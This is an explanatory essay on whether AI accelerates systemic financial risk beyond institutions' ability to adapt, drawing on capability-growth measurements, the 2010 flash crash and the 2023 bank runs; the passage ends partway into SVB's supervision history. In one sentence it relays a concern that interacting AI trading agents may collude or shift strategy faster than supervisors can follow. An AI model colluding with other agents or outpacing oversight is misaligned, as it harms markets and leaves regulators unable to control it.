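# Can AI speed up systemic risks faster than institutions adapt?

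## The claim and how to measure it

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a connected system spreads until the whole system stops working. The standard example is a bank run. A bank lends out deposits for years, but customers can withdraw them at any moment. If enough depositors panic at once, the bank has to sell its bonds and loans quickly, at whatever price buyers offer. These sales lower the value of the same assets at other banks, whose depositors begin to worry too, and banks that looked sound a week earlier start to fail. Local bank failures spread through the financial system this way in the 1930s.

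Many regulators and researchers now argue that artificial intelligence makes such risks faster and more complex than the institutions responsible for containing them can handle. The argument joins three premises:

1. AI makes systemic risks faster or more complex than they would otherwise be.
2. Institutions adapt more slowly than those risks change.
3. The difference causes serious harm.

All three have to hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that AI speeds up a crisis requires comparing that crisis with a similar one in which AI played little part. Events that began before capable AI agents existed (systems that carry out sequences of actions by themselves, rather than only answering questions) can serve as comparisons. American share prices plunged and recovered in well under an hour in May 2010, depositors drained Silicon Valley Bank within days in March 2023, and the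 European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Ordinary trading algorithms and banking apps already made crises very quick, so only speed beyond theirs can count as AI's contribution.

Showing that institutions adapt more slowly than risks grow requires measuring the speed of both. Showing harm requires separate evidence, because an institution can be years late without anyone suffering if companies protected themselves in the meantime or the danger faded.

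### What counts as systemic

Two people can agree with the claim and mean different things by it, since European law alone uses "systemic risk" in three ways. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) compares them. In financial regulation, the term means a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the EU's internal market and the real economy. In this sense, the system itself breaks down, as in a bank run.

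The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has no single definition of systemic risk and doesn't require anything to collapse for a risk to count. It lists four groups of risks that platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public security, and harm to public health and minors, including gender-based violence.

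The AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other firms build on it. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that is already becoming outdated.

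Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. When a better model appears, an older one can drop out of the category even though its use and dangers have not changed. The definition also departs from decades of work on finance, where the danger lies in how the parts of a system interact. A financial regulator would treat a run accelerated by ordinary trading software as systemic, but the AI Act would not cover it at all. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to labour-market effects and risks to human autonomy. These may be grave, but they have no obvious moment of failure. The financial meaning works best for a test of speed, because we can date when a system stops doing its job.

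### How AI could amplify the risk

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues explain how AI could increase systemic risk in finance in a policy note that draws on their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole. They begin with weaknesses that finance has even without AI. Banks fund long loans with deposits that customers can withdraw immediately, many firms hold the same assets, firms have complex claims on one another, some services have very few suppliers, and debt magnifies losses. They then identify five features of AI that worsen these weaknesses.

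One feature is concentration. A few companies supply the leading models, so a failure at one supplier reaches many banks at once, and few rivals exist because models are expensive to build. Another is model uniformity. Firms that rely on the same few models will tend to read a shock in the same way and sell the same assets. Complex models are also difficult to monitor, which hides from supervisors who is exposed to whom through clients of clients. A fourth feature is overreliance. Users who trust a model stop consulting other sources, and when an error comes to light they can lose that trust quickly enough to start a run. The last feature is speed, which shortens the time between a shock and everybody's reaction to it and makes a process that has gone wrong harder to stop.

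Of these, only speed makes a crisis unfold faster. Concentration, uniformity and overreliance make it spread more widely, and would do so even if every model worked at human speed. Poor monitoring delays detection. The "faster" and "more complex" parts of the claim therefore need separate tests, and a regulator could fix one problem without affecting the other.

Cecchetti and colleagues reason from mechanisms about risks that may emerge, so their work makes it plausible that AI amplifies systemic risk but does not establish the size of the effect. Their view of institutions is less pessimistic than the claim. They judge that recalibrating existing tools, above all the capital and liquidity that banks must hold, is "likely sufficient", though concentrated suppliers and uniform models may require more fundamental change. But this depends on supervisors having the staff and computing tools to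 follow what banks do. They warn that a supervisor who oversees machine-learning systems with conventional tools "will be blind to emerging risks", and that crises would then become more frequent and more severe.

### Matching the danger to the response

"Fast" can mean two things here. Event speed is how long a single crisis takes to go from trigger to serious damage, which may be seconds, days or months. Pace of change is how quickly the kind and size of the danger change, for example as AI models improve. One can be fast while the other is slow. A market crash may last minutes even though the trading practices behind it took a decade to develop, and a break-in at a company may take weeks even though the attackers' tools improve every few months.

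In an emergency response, an institution uses powers it already has to contain a crisis that everyone can see, as when a central bank lends to a failing bank over a weekend. Institutional adaptation is a lasting change in an institution's rules, powers, skills or tools that equips it for a new danger, such as a stricter liquidity rule or a newly recruited team of specialists.

The speed of a crisis should be compared with the speed of the emergency response, including any measures that authorities have automated in advance. Markets can crash in minutes while parliaments take years to legislate, but this shows almost nothing about whether institutions can keep up, because a rule agreed beforehand can stop trading automatically. Institutional adaptation should be compared with how quickly the risks themselves change. The two comparisons are connected because emergency powers become outdated.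 If the danger changes and nobody adapts the institution, it will face the next crisis with tools designed for the previous one.

### Three lags

An institution's delay has three parts. Recognition lag is the time from when a danger appears until the institution knows about it. Decision lag is the time from recognition until the institution decides on a binding measure. Implementation lag is the time from that decision until the measure works in practice.

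The division comes from the economics of fiscal and monetary policy. Milton Friedman used a version of it in 1948 to explain why governments that try to smooth out the business cycle may make it worse. Statisticians need time to notice a recession, legislators need time to approve spending, and the money takes time to reach shops and payrolls. By then the recession may be over, and the extra spending adds to a boom. Rules for AI that arrive late can also be worse than no rules.

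Splitting the delay into parts is useful because each part needs a different remedy. Better monitoring shortens recognition but doesn't help a deadlocked legislature pass a law, and a law passed quickly achieves little if the agency has no staff to enforce it. The measured delay also depends on the starting date, which might be when a laboratory first demonstrates a dangerous capability, when a criminal first uses it, or when the damage becomes public. These dates can be months apart. An institution that acts on an early warning may have no recognition lag if the delay is measured from one of the later dates.

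*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay differently, into three lags. The paper is about embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that combine AI with physical action, and mainly about their effects on work. Observational lag is the time until the use of these machines and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to when support reaches the people affected.

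Liu's warehouse example shows how long the observational part can last. Robots take over the carrying, while workers go on picking, packing and checking. They keep their job titles, so employment statistics show no change, even though the content and pace of the work have changed a good deal.

Observational lag is close to recognition lag. Institutional lag can end earlier than decision lag, because Liu counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, along with a new enforceable duty, a funded adjustment scheme or the delivery of material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end either lag. Distributive lag has no exact counterpart among the three lags from economics, because it concerns who gets help and when, while implementation lag concerns only whether the measure works. Liu also warns against judging by durations alone. If companies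 report only a small share of their robots, a government may respond promptly to everything it can see and still be far behind.

### Where the idea comes from and who holds it

The worry is much older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can predict its effects, but that by the time the effects are plain, it is so entrenched that changing it is expensive and slow. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. He recommended favouring technologies that stay flexible and introducing them in steps small enough to learn from.

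A related thesis, known as the pacing problem, is that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The standard academic treatment is a 2011 book by Gary Marchant and colleagues on the growing gap between emerging technologies and their legal and ethical oversight. In 2009, Larry Downes had put the thesis more starkly, writing that technology changes exponentially but social, economic and legal systems change only incrementally. Some legal scholars dispute that law generally lags behind technology.

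The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies, though people often mention them together. Faster institutions would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because a regulator who can act within a day still has to know what to do, and the evidence may not exist yet.

The *International AI Safety Report* centres on Collingridge's version of the difficulty. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This supports the idea of a recognition lag, in which institutions learn of dangers late.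 The report does not say that institutions cannot catch up, and it makes no policy recommendations.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the June 2026 speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI capability was growing exponentially and that the growth itself appeared to be accelerating. Breeden said that central banks had been surprised that spring and should expect more surprises, so they need policy frameworks, skills and structures "ready for more frequent technology surprises". Breeden treats the gap between AI progress and institutional adaptation as one that institutions can still close.

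The most quotable figure supporting the claim comes from a survey reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), in which 81% of the experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. The survey was a Policy Delphi, a method in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds to map their disagreements. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all.

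The 81% comes from the first round alone and represents 18 of 22 people. The other four were neutral, and nobody called the outcome unlikely. Only two of the 22 came from industry. The second round moved on to policy options, so the panelists never reconsidered their answers after seeing one another's reasons, as they would in a classic Delphi panel. One respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true", and pointed to the EU's data protection law and the AI Act, which avoid tying their rules to a particular technology.

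The study is good evidence that European specialists in AI policy widely shared this expectation in mid-2024, but weak evidence that the expectation is correct. The panel's views on how to keep the AI Act up to date are perhaps more useful. In the second round, 84% rated enough resources for enforcement as important, ahead of anything in the drafting of the law. This suggests that much of the problem is implementation lag, which money and staff can shorten.

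### How fast AI is changing

Researchers regularly measure one side of the claim, the pace at which AI models improve. They express it as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year.

The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. METR times human experts on software tasks, then gives AI agents the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time the humans took. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks,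 combined with the old estimates for early models, and found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period.

Growth has sped up recently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calculates from METR's results that the horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI also has its own series for cyberattack skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. A third series, from the firm Lyptus Research, also shows growth speeding up, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive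 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Tasks and success rate | Period or estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% (Ziegler and colleagues) | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software, 80% (AISI, from METR's data) | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Cyber, 80% (AISI) | estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
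| Cyber, 80% (AISI) | since late 2024, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Cyber, Lyptus Research (The Decoder) | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

METR's newest results date from 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), but models do worse where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new evaluations for METR, the models produced none that its staff considered useful.

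The pace may also be rising again. METR studied the AI company Anthropic in autumn 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the extra speed probably comes from AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the estimate.

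METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. METR measures difficulty by how long the task would take a person new to the project, who would need longer than an experienced colleague. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most human work that lasts for months requires collaboration (METR, 2026). By May 2026, METR was calling its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

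In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any claim that a given model can do "a day's work".

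Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. The step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the length by ten. Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress, and a period of rapid growth may partly reflect a range where added length makes little difference to difficulty.

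AI seems to be advancing more slowly in real work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Institutions face AI as people actually use it, so for some dangers the relevant pace may be well below the one in the table.

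AISI's tests could underestimate or overestimate how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI limits how much computing a model can use on each task, which understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve with it. But the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and AISI says its results do not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer measure the upper limit of such a model's ability.

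All these series measure what models can do. How much systemic risk follows depends on who can use the models, how well the targets defend themselves and how tightly connected the systems are. None of these factors has a known doubling time.

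## The 2010 flash crash and automatic trading halts

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened more than a decade before capable AI agents existed. It shows how quickly a market could be broken by ordinary trading software and repaired by exchanges and regulators.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already worried that day about Greece's finances and an uncertain British election, and by 2:00 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones Industrial Average had lost 161 points, about 1.5%, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Congress two weeks later. Staff of the SEC, which oversees American stock markets, investigated the crash jointly with staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report at length and adds an analysis of trading in the futures contract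 where the trouble began.

That contract was the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The Los Angeles Times (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm that had built its business on buying and holding shares.

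The firm left the selling to a program that was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. According to the joint report, the same firm had once needed more than five hours for a sale of the same size, using manual orders and programs that took price into account. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

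The reselling created a feedback loop because Waddell & Reed's program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program would try to sell 1,800, even though there were no new buyers.

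The E-mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The main share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes. At its lowest point the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points.

By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. The software guards against chains of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If the chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, trading pauses before the orders execute. Traders can still place,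 change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day.

Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had started. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The pause hardly delayed the seller, so it seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return. Prices might also have recovered without the pause, and a single episode isn't enough to tell.

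Individual shares had no such coordinated pause, and trading in them was disrupted for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some securities sold for a cent or less because the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

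The crash did not require a program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' purchases and sales followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. These firms and slower market makers did not have the capacity to absorb Waddell & Reed's sale. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what it wanted to sell.

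### How long the repairs took

During the crash, the response was as fast as the danger because the exchange had automated it in advance. Permanent rule changes took between five weeks and ten years.

| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | Preliminary findings of the SEC and CFTC staffs | 12 days |
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves circuit breakers for S&P 500 shares | 35 days |
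| 10 September 2010 | Extension to the Russell 1000 index and some funds | 4 months |
| 30 September 2010 | Final staff report | nearly 5 months |
| June 2011 | Extension to all nationally listed shares | 13 months |
| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves price bands | 25 months |
| 8 April 2013 | Price bands start for the largest shares | 35 months |
| 8 October 2013 | Price bands start for the remaining shares | 41 months |
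| June 2020 | Brokers begin reporting to the consolidated audit trail | 10 years |

A circuit breaker is a rule, set in advance, that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. Under the rules the SEC (2010) approved that June, trading in a share stopped on every exchange for five minutes if its price had moved 10% or more in the previous five minutes. The exchanges drafted the rules and expected to start applying them the day after approval. The rules ran as a pilot, initially until December, which let the exchanges correct mistakes. The SEC (2010) widened the pilot in September.

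According to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the final explanation of the crash came out almost four months after the first circuit breakers. The SEC could act before it fully understood the crash because pausing trading after a large price move works in much the same way whatever caused the move. Rules aimed at one cause, such as a particular kind of selling program, would have had to wait for the investigation.

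The circuit breakers, however, reacted only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a share. Price bands, which regulators call "limit up, limit down", prevent such trades. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the bands are set a fixed percentage above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a share averaging $100 with a 5% band, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands are twice as wide near the opening and close, when prices normally move more.

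The SEC also changed the rules for halting the whole stock market. The old rules required a fall of 10, 20 or 30% in the Dow, and the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger a halt. The new thresholds are falls of 7, 13 and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

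Investigators waited much longer for a complete record of who had ordered what. In 2010 the data were scattered among exchanges and brokers. In July 2012 the SEC adopted a rule for a consolidated audit trail, one database of all orders and trades in American shares and options, and in November 2016 it approved the industry's plan for it. After the market turmoil of August 2015, a senior SEC official was still saying that the trail would help to analyse such events, Markets Media reported.

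That delay added to the recognition lag, and efforts to explain the flash crash show why the lag matters. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with trying to push the E-mini price down on the day of the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. The joint report had not mentioned him. Researchers also still disagree about whether any of Waddell & Reed's sell orders were meant to execute immediately, according to Kirilenko and colleagues.

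### When halts added to the disorder

The first severe test of the new rules came on Monday, 24 August 2015, when a sell-off that began in Asia reached New York. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, according to the SEC staff study excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. Shares of more than a fifth of the companies in the index fell at least 10% below their previous close during the first 15 minutes.

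A fall of 7% should have halted the whole market instantly, but the halt depended on the official index, which never fell that far. The index uses prices from the exchange where each share is listed, and the New York Stock Exchange opens many shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the index was still using Friday's closing prices, so it lagged the market by minutes and had fallen only 5.2% when the shares held by SPY had lost 8% at live prices.

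Meanwhile, price bands halted trading in hundreds of individual securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Dealers keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely when part of the basket hasn't opened for trading or when trading in the ETF keeps being halted.

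Two details of the rules made repeated halts more likely. If no shares changed hands in the opening auction, the bands were centred on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which could be far from a sensible price. Trading could also restart after a pause before new bands were in place, and some exchanges allowed the reopening price to differ only slightly from the last trade price. A security could therefore reopen at an outdated price, move sharply and be halted again. The ICI, which represents investment funds, noted that some halts came within a minute of trading opening or reopening.

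It is harder to say how much of the volatility the halts caused. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that opening procedures and trading rules had made it worse, and some ETF traders agreed. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* described a survey of fund providers, market makers and exchange officials that found a consensus for changing the halts but no agreement on how. But about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt, and a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 swung wildly even though every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

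In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that halts were seven times as likely in the quarter of ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume as in the quarter with the smallest. Halts were also five times as likely where offers to buy and sell had shrunk most. So some of the halts were responses to real strain. Gerig and Murphy use halts as a sign of volatility and do not test whether one halt led to another.

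The repairs took longer than introducing the first circuit breakers had. From July 2016 the bands used the previous day's closing price when a share had no opening trade. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found fewer halts in such shares after the change, but more long periods when the best offer to buy or sell lay outside the bands, where nobody could accept it. In January 2017 the SEC approved a further change, described in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017), that prevents trading in a share from restarting after a pause until price bands are in place.

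As the coronavirus pandemic spread in 2020, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered 15-minute market-wide halts on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, though the exchanges operate the halts and so were partly judging their own work. The halts also did not address the reasons for selling. The index closed 12% down on 16 March and reached its lowest point a week later, on the day the Federal Reserve expanded its emergency programmes.

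### What AI agents could change

In June 2026, trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, according to a practitioners' review that Breeden cited. Breeden added that this could change quickly. But automated trading is already routine. High-frequency traders accounted for roughly 55% of American trading volume, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016). AI agents would therefore enter markets where automated systems already react faster than any person can.

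For now, generative AI may have more effect on how traders build their strategies. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026), the International Monetary Fund's financial counsellor, expects it to speed up coding and testing, so that firms can introduce a strategy sooner and drop it sooner if it fails. The mix of strategies that regulators face would then change more often, but individual crashes would not necessarily be faster.

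The larger worry about single crashes is herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. Breeden warned that AI agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility under stress. A self-exciting process, in which each event makes further events more likely, is a simple way to model how large this effect is.

Suppose a fund has to sell shares because its losses have reached a limit. The sale lowers the price, which pushes other funds to their limits. Let n be the average number of further forced sales that each forced sale directly triggers. One initial sale leads on average to n sales in the next round, n² in the round after that, and so on. For n below 1, the expected total, including the initial sale, is

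1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

When n is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until the holders have nothing left to sell or enough buyers appear. The table also gives the expected total if a halt ends the cascade after five further rounds.

| n | Expected total without a halt | With a halt after five further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.3 |
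| 1.1 | no limit | 7.7 |

A small increase in n has a much larger effect when n is already near 1. Raising n from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 11% to the expected total, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. A market can therefore seem stable for years while its traders grow more alike, then react violently to an ordinary-sized shock. Halts also matter most when n is high, because at 0.5 the cascade is nearly over before the halt begins.

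Reaction speed is not in the formula. Faster agents complete the same rounds in less time, which gives people less chance to intervene, but the total stays the same unless speed also changes n. Speed might change n if sales arrive before buyers can place new orders. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have helped by giving buyers time to place those orders, which in effect lowered n. Price bands depend less on reaction time because they block trades beyond a set price however quickly orders arrive.

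An average also doesn't show what happens when agents share a model. If each sale puts pressure on ten other funds, and each fund has a 5% chance of selling in response, n is 0.5. The chance that all ten sell is about one in ten trillion if they decide independently, but 5% if they all rely on one model that gives them the same answer. The average for that round is 0.5 in both cases. But if the model's output remains "sell" as the price falls, every sale triggers ten more, and n is effectively 10 for as long as that lasts.

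*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, develops a far more general mathematical version of this argument. In their model, a fault in a shared AI model hits every agent built on it, so adding more such agents does not spread the risk. Cascades have a critical threshold, as they do at n = 1. The paper recommends limiting how much firms depend on any one model before trouble starts, because monitoring and later detection cannot remove the shared risk.

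Nagaraj and Lee's strongest result is that no monitoring or intervention during an event can replace prevention. It applies to irreversible harm and assumes that no check can catch the harmful action in time. Share trading fits these conditions less well, since exchanges can block trades outside the price bands and cancelled the worst trades of 2010. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and call fitting the model to real data the central open problem, so their work does not yet show how close any market is to the threshold.

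Simulations might narrow that uncertainty. In Project Logos, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, place agents built on language models in a simulated financial market. The three institutions want to learn which features of an agent's design could drive herding. Breeden reported no results in June. Such a simulation could compare designs under identical shocks, which real markets never offer, though its value depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use.

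Breeden also wanted this work to explore safeguards. One is to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. Another is a market-wide mechanism, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised it as a research question and did not propose a design. American exchanges can already stop the whole market when prices fall far enough. A switch aimed at faulty models could leave other traders free to buy, but someone would have to know which orders came from which model.

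Adrian said at the same forum that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private markets, fragmented markets, and over-the-counter markets, where dealers and clients trade directly without a central exchange. He worries that AI will bring the stock market's speed and automation to these markets, where safeguards are weaker. Interacting AI agents may also collude or change strategy faster than supervisors can follow.

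The market for US government bonds, much of which trades over the counter, had its own crisis in March 2020. Investors rushed to sell, dealers could not absorb the sales, and prices became unreliable in what is normally one of the world's easiest markets to trade in. No automatic halt covered these trades. The Federal Reserve had to decide to step in, and it bought hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds over the following weeks.

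## The 2023 bank runs and AI-managed liquidity

Banks have no circuit breaker for withdrawals. A bank that stops paying its depositors has usually already failed, so a run continues until depositors calm down, the money runs out or the authorities step in. All three happened within a week in March 2023, beginning at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology start-ups.

Official reviewers traced the 2023 bank runs to bad management, rising interest rates, nervous depositors and slow supervision. AI did not cause the crisis, so it shows how fast a run could move with online banking, smartphones and social media alone.

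### A quarter of the deposits in a day

SVB's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). By the end of 2022, over 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors could lose that money if the bank failed. SVB had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15.2 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap nearly equal to its $15.5 billion in capital.

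On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion in new capital. The next day, customers withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and requests for another $100 billion were queued for Friday. Together, these came to roughly 86% of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday.

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) gives figures for earlier runs. Dividing each run's outflow by its length in days gives a rough daily speed.

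| Bank and start of run | Outflow | Business days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, May 1984 | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Wachovia, September 2008 | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | 25%, with 62% more expected the next day | 1 | 25% |
| Signature Bank, March 2023 | 20%, with 9% more expected the next day | 1 | 20% |
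| First Republic, March 2023 | 57% | 5 to 10 | 6 to 11% |

Smartphones explain only part of the difference in speed, according to the St. Louis Fed. Large companies could already withdraw money electronically in the late 1970s, and later did so during the run on Continental Illinois. Newer technology may have saved smaller depositors between a few hours and a day or two. SVB's depositors were more unusual than its technology. Many were start-ups with the same venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw, and they talked to one another during the run. The speed came largely from many people making the same decision at once. AI could have a similar effect if it gave many companies the same advice.

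The run also spread to other banks. *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) identified them from records of payments between banks, counting a run when a bank's net payments fell more than five standard deviations below normal. Twenty-two banks met this test, five on Friday 10 March and 19 on Monday 13 March, with two on both days.

### Sixteen months and one weekend

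The Fed, SVB's main federal supervisor, did not recognise the danger until 2021. Its examiners had rated the bank's liquidity, its ability to pay out cash when customers want it, as "strong", so they examined it only lightly. A larger team took over as SVB grew, and on 2 November 2021 it sent the bank six findings about liquidity. One was that SVB's stress test assumed a gradual problem instead of a sudden one.

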